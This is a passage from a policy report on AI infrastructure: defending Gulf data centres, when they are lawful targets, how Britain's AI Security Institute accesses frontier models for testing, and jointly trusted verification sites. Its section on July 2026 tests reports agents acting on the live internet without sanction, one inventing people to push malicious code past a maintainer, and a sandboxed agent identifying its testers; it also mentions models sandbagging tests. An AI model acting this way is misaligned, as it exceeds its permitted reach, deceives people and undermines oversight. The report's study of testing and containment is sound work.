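If a one-gigawatt campus is split into ten 100-megawatt sites, an attacker who can close one site removes a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it, but the defender has ten places to protect. The sites also need separate power supplies, or one damaged substation could stop several of them. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach to power, security* (2026) reported in November that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE's head of cyber security, says protection has to cover substations, cable routes and undersea links.

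Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including military data. Rock protects the machines well, but an underground gigawatt cluster still has to release a gigawatt of heat into the open air, so an attacker who can't reach the chips can aim at the cooling equipment.

Air defence ranges from cheap jammers and nets to systems that shoot drones down. If a system stops each drone with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Even with a 99% success rate, it is about 18%. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor several million, so Iran can afford to keep trying. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect against a sustained attack by cheap drones.

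Backup copies are by far the cheapest protection. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Recovery would be even easier for a frontier developer, because it already keeps its weights at home and would lose only computing capacity in an attack. A hospital in Bahrain has much more to lose if local rules require it to keep its records inside the country.

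### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective, which armed forces may attack, if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising all or part of it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the definition binds them as customary law.

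Suppose 3% of the machines in a commercial data centre near Abu Dhabi are used to choose targets for the US Air Force, and the rest serve banks, hospitals and shops. The targeting work contributes to military action, and stopping it would help the Air Force's enemy. On the prevailing view, the whole building is therefore a military objective.

The answer would be different if the cloud company merely had a contract with the Pentagon and did the military work in Virginia. It depends on the use of the particular building, or on its "purpose", which means its expected future use. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume the building is civilian. Calling a data centre critical infrastructure makes no difference, because the law recognises only military objectives and civilian objects, as another Just Security article explains.

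An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about which harm to a shared data centre counts. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that an attacker can't hit separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so in its view an attacker would have to weigh the loss of servers used by banks and hospitals. Under both views, foreseeable deaths from a hospital losing its systems would count, but customers being unable to check their bank balances would not.

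Cloud computing complicates the calculation because the Air Force might move its targeting software to another site within minutes. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that backups do not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite advantage. Just Security largely agrees, but points out that backups make the advantage smaller, so the same civilian harm is easier to call excessive.

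Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, concluded that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, since nothing public indicated that the sites did military work. They added that even if the sites did such work, the strikes might have been indiscriminate, because a drone can't single out the military servers. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) found a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence work or targeting. Just Security found too little public information to judge definitively.

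Most of this disagreement is about what was running on the machines. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises, so Amazon's Gulf sites are less likely to have stored it, though other armed forces could have used them. Iran's stated reason also weakens its case, because if it attacked to find out what the building did, it evidently didn't know. Moffet and Travers's point about shared buildings is easier to dispute, since it would protect almost any military computing that shared a building with enough civilian computing.

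The United States and Israel may also have attacked data centres. Moffet and Travers report that the two countries bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says one was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. There is also too little information to judge whether these strikes were lawful.

### What a host risks

Iran fired at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the data centres were only some of its targets. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the Iranian argument that the UAE exposed its own projects by hosting and helping those forces. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, went further and warned governments and companies in the region not to provide money, land or energy to AI firms that aid attacks on Iran. A host could therefore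 face threats for selling electricity to such a firm's data centre, even if it barred American bombers from its bases.

A host far from the fighting may not know that a data centre on its territory is being used in a war. Ireland, for example, is militarily neutral and has many American data centres. If the US military used one of them to choose targets, Ireland's government might not find out until the other side complained or attacked. UNIDIR warns that attacks on such sites could spread a war to neutral states.

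The law of neutrality doesn't settle the matter. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutral powers forbids warring states to move troops through neutral territory, but it does not require the neutral state to stop them from using telephone and telegraph lines there, provided it treats both sides alike. Renting out storage looks fairly similar to leaving a telephone line open, but running software that chooses targets is much harder to describe that way.

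A host can reduce the danger of attack by keeping military work out of civilian data centres. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack, and Moffet and Travers argue that this requires physical separation. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained units for the Pentagon. A host that can't get full separation could at least keep military work away from the systems of hospitals and banks. It needs to put this in the hosting agreement, because compliance will be hard to check later.

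### Who defends the site

At an American air base abroad, American forces can guard the perimeter and, with the host's agreement, bring their own interceptor missiles. Amazon can hire guards and hang protective nets at its data centres, but it can't operate a Patriot battery. UNIDIR notes that commercial data centres were never meant to withstand military attack, and that states and companies have yet to clarify which of them should protect such sites.

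A private campus in Abu Dhabi relies on the Emirati armed forces, which must also defend airports, oil terminals and the desalination plants that supply drinking water. If a large attack leaves them short of interceptors, OpenAI's cluster will probably not be their first priority, nor should it be. G42 and Humain say they will harden their sites but have not given details.

American forces in the region may help defend data centres. The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain* reports that US Central Command said it had shot down two Iranian drones launched towards Bahrain. But Bahrain still lost its entire Amazon cloud region, even though it hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet. Bases also attract fire, and a missile that misses Al Dhafra could land on the Stargate campus. Interceptors beside the campus would help to stop such missiles, but they are themselves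 military objectives, so Iran would have a lawful reason to fire at them.

Published American promises to defend AI facilities abroad by name are hard to find. The closest is probably President Trump's executive order of October 2025 on Qatar, which treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. That wording could cover a large data centre, but a president can revoke the order. Bahrain signed a security agreement with the United States in 2023 under which the two governments consult immediately if someone attacks either country, but it did not prevent the strikes on Amazon.

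The home state may not want to go further, because a promise to defend every American cluster abroad could draw it into wars it would otherwise avoid. Brookings also notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. An agreement can at least settle who pays for air defences, who provides warning of an attack, and what priority the site gets when interceptors run short.

A host that fails to defend a site might owe compensation. Leeds Beckett University (2026) considers whether Amazon could claim compensation under an investment treaty. Many treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which arbitrators usually interpret as a duty of reasonable care rather than a guarantee. In 1990 a tribunal found that Sri Lanka had not taken reasonable precautions and ordered it to compensate a Hong Kong company that had lost its shrimp farm during a military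 operation against rebels. Bahrain could probably argue in its defence that reasonable precautions do not stop every drone.

### What the war costs an investor

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who has opposed building American AI data centres in the Middle East since before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but expensive. Even without that expense, the wartime costs estimated in a July Just Security article would probably make data centres less profitable in the UAE than in the United States. The estimate draws on a financial model by two of the article's authors.

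A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion, a tenth of the announced price of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, and a third of that is spent on things other than computing equipment. The estimate's 10% rise in those other costs adds $100 million. Insurance at 0.5% of capital spending costs $15 million a year, or $180 million over twelve years before discounting. The six-month delay might cost $275 million, half of Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure for a year's delay at an American site of this size. The total is about $555 million, roughly the cost of a full year's delay, and half of it comes from the six-month delay.

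Just Security calls its assumptions relatively conservative, and its insurance figure looks low for a war zone. A premium of 0.5% covers an insurer's expected losses only if the chance of losing the whole site is no more than one in 200 a year. Johnson, in *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point*, a blog post very hostile to American policy, puts the number of data centres in the region at roughly 233. If that is right, Iran had already damaged about one in 78 when it hit three in the first days of the war, although not all of them were total losses. Just Security's estimate also leaves out the cost of interceptors, the cost of burying a site and the revenue lost after a strike.

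These costs need not stop construction, because the host can pay them. The UAE wants an AI industry for political reasons as well as profit, and it could offer cheaper electricity or pay for the air defences itself. Microsoft, at least, still finds the region attractive. In September it announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

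## Where frontier models are tested, and who holds the weights

Testing needs only modest power, so a government can put an evaluation facility almost anywhere, including inside a base that its own forces already defend. The harder problem is keeping secrets between a tester and a developer that are often in different countries. The developer wants to protect its weights, and the tester wants to protect its questions because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

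Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that mostly tests American models, is the best-documented case.

### Three places to run a test

If AISI wants to know whether a new American model could help someone make a nerve agent, it can connect over the internet to the developer's servers in, say, Virginia. The weights stay there, and only the developer's staff can see them. The developer also controls the servers, so AISI's questions stay private only if the developer promises not to record them and keeps that promise. American law applies to the servers and British law to the testers. The US government may also treat the connection as an export, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models.

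AISI's staff could instead work at the developer's site in California. The developer can let them examine the weights under supervision, on machines with no outside connection. Because the developer owns the machines, it may be able to recover the test questions later. American law governs the site and, for most purposes, the visitors.

The developer could instead send a copy of the weights to a facility in Britain. AISI would control the machine, and the developer would not see the test questions. British law would apply to the copy, so a British court could order someone to hand it over. American export law could also still apply to the copy in Britain if the US government chose to control it.

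| | Remote connection | Visit to the developer's site | Weights at the tester's facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the weights | Developer | Developer, and testers under supervision | Developer and tester |
| Who can see the secret questions | Tester, and the developer unless it keeps no records | Tester, and possibly the developer | Tester |
| Who controls the machine running the model | Developer | Developer | Tester |
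| Whose law applies | The server's location, and the tester's own state | The developer's site | The tester's state, and possibly the home state's export law |

Confidential computing could in principle protect both sides' secrets if the developer released its key only to a chip running software that both had approved. However, the chip would be in AISI's building, where physical attacks such as TEE.fail would be possible as well as software attacks. The method would therefore protect the developer much better against a careless tester than against a determined state.

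Tests of AI agents often involve two machines in different countries. For example, the model can run in Virginia while the agent's tools and the simulated network it has to attack run in London. The developer then controls the model, and the tester controls what the agent can reach.

### What more access lets a tester find

How much of a model a tester sees depends on more than the tester's location. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI.

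*Black-box access* covers only the model's answers and basic documentation. Testers can see what the model does for an ordinary user and may find ways around its safeguards. But if the model gives no useful answer about nerve agents, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge, is refusing to share it or is deliberately underperforming.

*Grey-box access* also gives the tester part of the model's workings. The tester may see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, so the tester can ask the refused questions again. Probabilities can reveal answers that the model gives only some of the time. If the model has a 20% chance of naming the right chemical each time it is asked, a tester who asks once will probably miss it, but someone who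 asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

*White-box access* covers the model's weights, the values it computes as it runs, its training data and the developer's own safety findings. A tester with this access can look for internal signs that the model recognises a test. They can also search the training data for the test questions; finding them there would suggest that a good score came from memory. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that black-box testers may misidentify why a model gave an answer.

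Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or wrongly conclude that it has one. Developers can provide grey-box access over the internet, but not full white-box access.

AISI has asked for something close to grey-box access. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said that good tests need a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning through the developer's servers. It also called for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, but did not ask for the weights.

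### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues drew on consultations and three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, with a total of 39 experts from AI developers, testing organisations, governments and civil society. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models and private or independent testers, but not government regulators, so it applies to a state body like AISI only by analogy.

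The paper lists seven risks. An outsider could steal the model, tamper with it, bypass its safeguards or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Someone could also expose secrets by accident, steal a tester's login details or keep using an account after the test ends. The paper rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each risk.

Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous form of access, because a malicious tester could insert hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Permission to read the weights is rated a high risk for theft. Asking the model ordinary questions is rated a medium risk for theft, because a rival can ask a very large number of them and train its own model on the answers. Access to the servers is especially hard to detect and revoke.

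The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. They cover how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, but not how likely an attack is, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a remote test by AISI is safer than a visit by a small private company. The LLaMA leak, the paper's example of accidental exposure, is more informative because Meta had sent the weights to outsiders, which is the arrangement that requires the most trust in them.

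The paper recommends that developers and testers agree on names for the levels of access, adopt common security practices and share what they learn from incidents. Developers would give testers only what each test needs, keep weights in secure environments that block exports, and make logins expire automatically. Testers would accept staff screening and destroy sensitive data afterwards. RUSI's summary adds that security concerns should not impede safety-critical tests.

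The paper recommends that the two sides log and review test sessions, and that developers watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, so that the questions stay secret. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to record how many questions arrive and how much data leaves, which could reveal large-scale copying, while AISI keeps the only record of the content.

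### Britain's access to American models

By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. According to its list of publications, it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic jointly with its American counterpart before their release in late 2024, and later formed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so AISI depends on American firms for nearly all its access to models.

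AISI's testing also depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

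Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, so either the policy allowed foreign tests once the Americans had finished, or it was less consistent than the official claimed.

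Britain regained access within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A British facility for holding weights would not have prevented the September gap, because Anthropic could have declined to send Mythos 5.1 there too. A law might give Britain more leverage over companies that want to sell there. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a legal duty. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not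 seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

The European Union has gone somewhat further. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals where appropriate. As Hurel and colleagues point out, the code doesn't define appropriate access. A developer would also face conflicting obligations if the EU required it to share a model and Washington forbade it to.

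### Has AISI ever held closed weights?

There is no public evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has held the weights of a closed frontier model. Everything it has published about its access is consistent with developers running the models on their own servers and giving AISI's testers special permissions. Most testing agreements are confidential, so a developer could have shared weights without disclosing it. AISI can download the weights of open models, like anyone else, and do white-box research on them without asking a developer.

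Information about AISI's computing is also thin. AI Tech Connect, a website of uncertain reliability, says that AISI relied for most of its first two years on developers' servers and a fairly small cluster of its own, then moved its research programme to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It also says that Isambard-AI gives AISI access to weights, but AISI would still need the developer to send the weights of any closed model. AISI's list of publications describes an exercise to find cloud misconfigurations in its research platform, which suggests that at least part of the platform runs in a commercial cloud.

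Britain has enough chips to run a closed model. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, would fill the memory of about 21 chips, or 0.4% of the total. Security is the larger obstacle, since a supercomputer shared by many academic users is not an obvious place to store weights that foreign intelligence services want.

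On 29 January 2026 the UK government published *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information from AI companies, security firms and universities about how to build secure AI computing systems and the obstacles to building them. It lists theft of weights and the compromise of security measures by autonomous agents among the possible attacks. AISI is working on the subject in a joint research programme with its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. The programme could eventually produce a design for a British site that developers would trust with weights, but the call did not announce one.

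### The July 2026 tests

The agents AISI was testing posed a more immediate security problem. In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

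In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents used a connection that AISI had left open and did not break out of their virtual machines. The actions began on 25 July, and unusual traffic set off a general security alarm on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Some of the tasks contained errors that made them appear impossible to complete within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

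Other testers had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited weaknesses in a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, as The Indian Express reported in August.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes with support from the NCSC. It had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. Under the plan in its incident report, staff must now justify internet access each time, and the monitoring should be able to block an action before it does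 damage. AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

Tests run in isolation can still be useful. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The agent attempted the same kind of attack in July, but the simulations put no real maintainer at risk. However, a simulation may leave out something an attacker would find on the real internet, so testers could underestimate what the model can do.

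A sealed room would also help keep the tests secret. In an experiment that AISI reported in April, a sandboxed agent worked out which organisation was testing it and reconstructed part of the organisation's recent research. With an open connection, it could have passed this information to someone outside.

### Who answers for harm in another country?

Suppose AISI tests an American model from London. The weights run in Virginia, the agent's tools run in London, and the agent deletes a company's files in Ohio.

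The company could try to sue Britain in an American court, but foreign states are generally immune. An exception covers some wrongful acts in the United States, but American courts read it narrowly. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad. English judges have been more generous to victims. In 2022 the High Court let a Saudi dissident in London sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

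The Ohio company would probably do better in an English court, since British law allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence. The company would argue that AISI chose the task, opened the internet connection and should have watched what the agent was doing. The company could also sue the developer at home, especially if the developer knew that the model behaved this way and hadn't warned AISI. The developer would reply that AISI had asked it to turn the filters off. The contract between AISI and the developer may divide the cost, but it can't stop the company from suing either one.

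Criminal law is less likely to help, because hacking offences usually require intent, and an AISI researcher who expected the agent to stay within its task did not intend any hacking.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its official bodies do, even when they exceed their instructions. AISI is part of the British government, so Britain could hardly disown its tests. Responsibility also depends on whether the act broke international law. Since 2018 Britain has maintained that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids every intrusion into another state's computers, while France takes a stricter view. On its own reading, Britain might therefore owe the United States nothing for a minor intrusion.

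When a private company runs the test, the link to a state is weaker. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan referred to a case in Australia this year in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation. The United States did not run that agent, but states can be responsible for failing to control private activity that harms their neighbours. In the classic case, the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for smoke from a private metal works that had damaged farmland in Washington State. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and governments still disagree about how far this duty extends to computers.

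In July AISI, without waiting for a court, notified GitHub, the American platform that hosted the software project, helped remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted others affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Britain now plans to introduce procedures for containing agent incidents and to amend a cyber security bill to cover how they are reported and reviewed. These measures would help British victims more than foreign ones. A testing agreement should specify who notifies victims abroad and who compensates them, because neither the tester nor the developer will want to settle that during an incident.

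### Should a government hold its own copy?

The best reason for a state to hold weights is to run tests it can't show to a company. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and the people trying to build them. If AISI sent a classified question about nerve agents to a commercial server, staff without clearance might see it. AISI's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, suggested developing secure ways to fine-tune models with sensitive data.

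In 2024 the United States' nuclear security agency tested an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment at home. Britain could ask to use a similar American site, and the two countries have shared nuclear weapons secrets since 1958. But Britain would have to show its test questions to the US government, and it may have some that it doesn't want to share.

Holding the weights would also make AISI more independent. A remote tester has to trust that the server is running the model the public will get, and the developer can withdraw access halfway through a test. With its own copy, AISI could finish the test and repeat it a year later with better methods.

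Each extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a tester's copy may be unusually attractive. AISI wants a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and a criminal would want the same version. AISI has also warned that testers' work might produce systems more dangerous than the originals.

Besides the 21 chips, the facility would need guards, security-cleared engineers and an isolated network, and someone would have to make each new model work on its machines. Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, so a British site with Nvidia chips would need either a converted version of Gemini or a second set of hardware. The developer might also have to send the site the software it uses to run the model, which is a trade secret.

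If AISI demanded weights, it could lose the access it already has. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and most would rather give a tester an account than send it the weights, their most valuable file. They would also have noticed that agents were acting on the live internet for about three days in July before AISI found out.

For most tests, a government gains too little from holding its own copy of the weights to justify the risk. Remote grey-box access is enough to measure a wide range of dangerous abilities, and testers who need to see inside a model can travel to where it is held. AISI has had an office in San Francisco since 2024, close to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

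Classified tests are a reasonable exception. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so a developer could lend it an encrypted copy of the weights on an isolated machine in Britain for that long, then withdraw the key. AISI would have to show that nobody had made a second copy, but its monitoring is new and doesn't yet have the track record to persuade a cautious developer.

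## Jointly trusted and international facilities in a host state

Britain and the American developers find it hard to agree on how much to show each other even though they are on the same side, and rival states would find it much harder. If the United States and China agreed that neither would release a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon, China would want proof that the newest American model complied. But the Americans would not hand over the weights, and China would not hand over its test questions. Testing over the internet would not provide that proof, since China would have to trust the Americans to run the right model.

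Several research groups have proposed a mutually trusted data centre, where one side could run its tests on a rival's model weights using machines that neither can secretly read or alter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that the rivals would build, maintain and secure together.

### How a test would work

The process starts in the developer's own data centre in, say, Virginia, where equipment computes a hash of the weights, a short string that identifies them, and sends it to China. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, but if the Americans later bring a different model to the test, its hash won't match.

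China also has to believe that the hash came from the model in real use. Confidential computing on the chips could confirm this, or devices on the network cables could record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device for all the data entering and leaving a site. The device sends only hashes to the other state, and the operator can monitor the outgoing line to check that it carries nothing else. Inspectors later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the data behind them to the trusted site. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

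The computers are the hardest part of a trusted site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes letting the inspecting state supply, guard and run the chips while the inspected state controls the room around them. If China were inspecting the United States, China would bring the computers, and the Americans would shield the room against radio signals, supervise the Chinese operators and search them on the way out. China could then trust the result, and the Americans could be fairly sure that the weights had not leaked.

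An American model may not run on Chinese chips, and China would suspect American chips of having hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Americans convert their software for Chinese hardware, which would take work but would also make a rigged chip less useful. *Part III* of a series on hardware for enforcing AI agreements (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs would have people in the factory, and inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, examining one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. This approach suits a small security processor better than an advanced AI chip, which is too complex to check completely after manufacture.

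The Americans then deliver the weights on an encrypted disk and send the key separately, and China does the same with its tests. Both sides have read the software that will run the tests, but the Americans have not seen the questions. The machines, which have no outside connection, check the weights against the hash and run the tests.

Only the test results leave the facility. A thousand pass-or-fail answers take up 125 bytes, and a terabyte of weights is eight billion times larger, so nobody could smuggle out the model this way. But 125 bytes is enough to describe a valuable training method. The Americans would want to check that the pattern of results contained no hidden message, which is difficult when they don't know the questions. A single pass or fail for the whole test would be much safer, but China would learn very little from it about a model that had narrowly failed.

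Good testers also usually choose each question after seeing the last answer. Baker and colleagues consider human auditors who volunteer to work in isolation, and AI agents whose memory the operators could wipe afterwards. Staff from third countries might be easier for both sides to accept, but a third-party organisation would take longer to set up and would not have a major power's intelligence service to help it spot cheating.

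Even a perfect test covers only the model that the Americans declare, so it can't reveal a second model in a secret data centre. A model might also deliberately underperform on the test.

### How soon it could exist

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as "Medium" and estimates that it would take one to six years. It describes its estimates as rough. The main difficulty is that a state could have planted a flaw in a chip at any of the companies that helped make it. Processors with open designs, which both sides could inspect, are far slower than AI chips. The two sides might therefore need to spend years jointly developing new AI chips for the site.

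The faster route is to use chips that nobody fully trusts and surround them with guards, isolated staff and strict limits on outgoing data. This needs less research but more political will, because each government has to accept more intrusion from the other.

Some of the software already works between cooperating organisations. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined United States or China.

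Physical attacks remain a weakness. Even *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, has to assume that whoever holds the machines will not attack the chips. At a jointly trusted site, someone would have to physically monitor the machines constantly. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to do this, including how to find hidden transmitters.

Simpler checks, such as counting the chips in a building, could begin sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though labour-intensive and not continuous.

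### Keeping the weights in a few known places

Testing a model before release doesn't show what people do with it afterwards. To find that out, inspectors would have to monitor every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights from the start in the data centre where the developer trains the model, and perhaps a few other data centres, and monitoring those sites closely.

A single stolen copy of the weights would defeat the plan to confine them, because the thief could run the model somewhere without inspectors. Confinement therefore requires security that can stop both insiders and the best state hackers, which Scher and Thiergart say could take many years to achieve.

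The rival must also be able to confirm that the security works, but a developer that shows Chinese inspectors how it guards its weights is helping China plan a theft. Inspectors may also need to see a lot, because the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows the secure network around the weight enclaves to include other data centres and remote offices, all of which must meet the standard.

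Confining a model's weights to two or three sites would exclude most of the states that want to host them. But if a developer served customers from copies in twelve countries, twelve governments would have to admit the inspectors, and the arrangement would be only as good as its weakest site. That is another reason for confinement. None of this can work for a model whose weights are already public.

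### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

States have put sensitive material under international control in a host country before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan. The store can hold 90 tonnes, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. An IAEA member can buy from the reserve if the member's normal supply fails, it can't find fuel on the market and it is complying with its safeguards agreement. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

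Under a host state agreement signed in August 2015, the IAEA owns and controls the uranium stored in Kazakhstan, while Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security under its own laws. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which had handled nuclear material for decades, operates the store under a contract with the agency. Foreign donors paid most of the cost, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The uranium arrived in late 2019.

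Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed a neighbour's consent as well as Kazakhstan's to supply fuel to reactors in other countries. It made a transit agreement with Russia in 2015 and another with China in 2017, so that neither neighbour controlled the only agreed route.

### CERN's two host states

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made an agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in 1965, when it expanded across the border. Its premises are inviolable in both countries, and its property is largely immune from their courts. Both countries must also let in the people CERN needs, whatever their nationality. In return, CERN must help the authorities prevent abuse of its immunities, and it uses arbitration for disputes with contractors who can't take it to court.

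CERN still needed local law despite its immunity. A company repairing a tunnel under France and Switzerland could have to follow French labour rules at one end and Swiss rules at the other. In 2010 CERN and its hosts agreed on a way to choose one country's law for such work. They also made an agreement on radiation safety so that CERN would not have to satisfy two systems.

CERN is a much better precedent for an AI site's legal status than for its secrecy. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so its immunities protect the laboratory's independence, not secrets. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. A testing site for the United States and China would have to keep working through such disputes.

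### Why uranium is easier to host than weights

The low-enriched uranium that the IAEA stores abroad is easier to safeguard than model weights. Inspectors can count and weigh the cylinders and check their seals, so they can tell if one has been stolen. Similar checks would not detect a copied model, because copying leaves the disk in place with its seal intact. Stolen weights are also ready to use, whereas low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can fuel a bomb.

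Chips resemble uranium more closely than weights do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would monitor countries' regulation of frontier models, and a separate agreement under which only countries that complied could import advanced chips. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for counting chips as the IAEA counts nuclear material, but counting chips does little to keep track of weights.

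Transit would be easier for AI, since a courier can carry an encrypted disk on an ordinary flight. But a third country could withhold export permission instead. If the site used American chips, the US government would have to license them for a building where Chinese officials worked, and keep the licence in place during any later trade dispute.

The uranium bank is closer to a different kind of AI facility, one that would guarantee access to a model when a supplier cuts a country off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. An international body could keep a copy of a model and run it for hospitals or cyber defenders during a cutoff. But the IAEA could buy uranium from commercial suppliers, while frontier developers sell only access to their best closed models and keep the weights. Unlike uranium, the model would also need replacing every year or so.

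### Neutral ground or a site in each country

Harack and colleagues assume that the developer's ordinary computing would stay in its own country and that the tests would take place on neutral territory. In Switzerland, for example, neither American nor Chinese police could enter the site on their own authority. If the agreement collapsed, neither rival would have the other's property on its soil. Other countries might also trust the results more, and one site could serve all of them.

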